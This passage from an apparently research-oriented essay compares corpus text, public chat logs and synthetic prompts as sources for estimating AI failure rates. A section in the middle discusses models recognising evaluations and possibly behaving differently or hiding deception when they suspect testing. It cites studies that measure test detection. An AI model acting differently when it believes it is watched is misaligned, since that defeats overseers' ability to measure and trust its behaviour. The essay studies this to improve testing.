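WildChat's conversations are old, but they probably predict failures in use because, like actual use, they consist of requests that people typed to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. Passages from pretraining corpora contain neither, so WildChat's success doesn't carry over to them.

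The errors in predictions from WildChat are more informative about corpora. These predictions were less accurate than those from recent private conversations, and least accurate for agentic failures, where current use differs most from WildChat. If error grows as text differs more from current use, web pages should give worse predictions than WildChat, because they differ more. This extrapolates from a few points, and part of the error came from the setup. It may also be wrong for particular tasks. If a tool summarises web pages, a corpus could easily be closer to its actual use than two-year-old chats about homework are.

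Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of failure rates on pretraining text with rates in usage logs. In one of the nearest studies, on a related question, Aerni and colleagues found similar rates of copied web text in answers to their own writing prompts and in real conversations. But their prompts were requests rather than documents, and a different mix of prompts would have given a different average, because explanatory writing produced 3 to 10 times as much overlap with the web as creative writing did.

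Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, collected real queries to an open-source chatbot and ran toxicity classifiers on them. Classifiers trained on existing datasets, mostly of social media posts, performed poorly. The study tested classifiers rather than chatbots, but it shows that a system's results on public writing can fail to predict its results on messages to a model.

An outside tester could do part of the missing comparison by running one model on 100,000 corpus passages and 100,000 WildChat conversations, with the same grader for both. If the two sets of failure rates differed by much more than a factor of 11, at least one set would have to be a poor estimate of failure rates in use.

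### Whether a model takes the text for a test

A failure rate can also be wrong because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. It might refuse a dangerous request because it expects someone to be checking, or misbehave because it concludes that the situation isn't real.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations in a fresh context and asked whether each came from ordinary use or an evaluation.

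| Source | Share that GPT-5.2 classified as evaluations |
|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% |
| Standard tests of alignment and capability | 98.9% to 100% |

The model relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

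In the replayed conversations, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier answers, which is the easiest case. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) studied conversations written by other models by having six models judge real conversations from each of the six. Which model wrote a conversation explained 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. Every model found Claude's conversations the most natural. This effect barely changed when the judging model rewrote up to the last nine messages. WildChat's longer conversations contain answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a current model may find them less natural than the 5.12% suggests.

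Models also differ in how well they recognise tests. Li and colleagues had 12 models score 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, giving a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation 89% of the time, counting ties as half. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, at 76%.

These studies compared conversations with standard tests, so they don't show whether a model would take a pasted web passage for a test. A page without a request may look odd, and the same instruction above every passage may too. But a page that arrives as a search result after an ordinary question looks like normal use. A tester can ask the model, in a separate context, whether each prompt seems to come from a test, and compare the answers with those for WildChat prompts.

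A model that recognises a test when asked may still behave the same way in it. The risk of a misleading result is greatest for failures such as deception, which a model might have reason to hide. It seems less serious for Haiku's false corrections, since a model that recognised the test would presumably try harder to get the sum right.

### Corpus text, chat logs and synthetic prompts

A tester without private logs has to choose between three imperfect kinds of text.

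| | Corpus text | Public chat logs | Synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Free, but the tester must turn documents into prompts | Free and ready to replay; agent sessions also need simulated tools | Cheap to generate in bulk; careful sets take expert time |
| Realism | Real writing, seldom addressed to a model | Real requests, from an unusual group of users | Often recognisable as tests |
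| Rare failures | Billions of passages, if web text triggers the failure | Up to a few million conversations | A targeted search finds them fastest but gives no rate |
| Privacy | Public pages, whose writers mostly never agreed to this use | Users agreed, but sensitive details remain | Little personal information |

The main advantage of chat logs is realism, but their users are not typical. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later release of WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. By about September 2024, simple factual lookups made up 49% of Copilot conversations but only 17% of WildChat's, while requests to generate text made up 12% of Copilot's and 55% of WildChat's. WildChat's users resembled Copilot's most active ones. Later WildChat conversations also included many copies of the same templates for jobs such as translation, which suggests that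 people were using programs to send requests to the free service.

The choice of chat log can change a result considerably. *ShareChat* (2025) found toxic language in 2.9% of user messages in its own collection. The same kind of classifier flagged 6.05% in the public log WildChat and 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public log. In ShareChat, models' answers were also more toxic when users were more toxic, so a tester measuring the toxicity of answers would probably get a higher rate from WildChat than from the other two.

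Synthetic prompts can cover subjects that no log contains, but language models are poor at imitating users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that chat models playing a user were worst at the opening message, which testers need most often. Synthetic prompts can still be adequate for ranking models. Sheahan and Carroll scored 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, and 11 of them also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating synthetic test conversations. The two rankings of those 11 models had a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly be measuring general quality, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about any particular failure.

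Corpora are larger than sets of conversations, which helps in testing for rare failures. If a test of 100,000 conversations finds no failures, the 3/*n* rule puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 3 in 100,000. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives 1 in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate its replays could measure. A corpus can supply hundreds of times more contexts, but the extra passages don't help if the failure occurs only in a long conversation or when a tool is broken.

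Public logs of agent sessions are newer than WildChat but harder to use, because replaying a session means imitating the files and services the agent would have used. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools in Codex sessions, and a second model tried to tell the real session from the simulated one. At first, the second model chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, once the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Most outsiders lack at least one of these resources.

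Agent logs can also be heavily clustered by project. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) began with 5,851 SWE-chat sessions and filtered them down to 716. A random draw of 100 sessions would have included about 31 from a single software project, so the researchers took at most four from each project, and their final 100 sessions covered 41 projects. Sheahan and Carroll, who checked WildChat against private logs, call for public agent data that a developer has checked in the same way.

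Privacy limits how far public logs can grow. WildChat's users consented twice to publication, and its makers automatically removed names and email addresses, but *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that later studies still found sensitive information. People who know that strangers will read their conversations may also avoid the medical, legal and personal questions they would ask in private. Web pages are already public, but their owners increasingly object to having them collected. According to *Consent in Crisis*, sites that bar AI crawlers accounted for about 1% of the tokens in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma in mid-2023 and 5 to 7% by April 2024.
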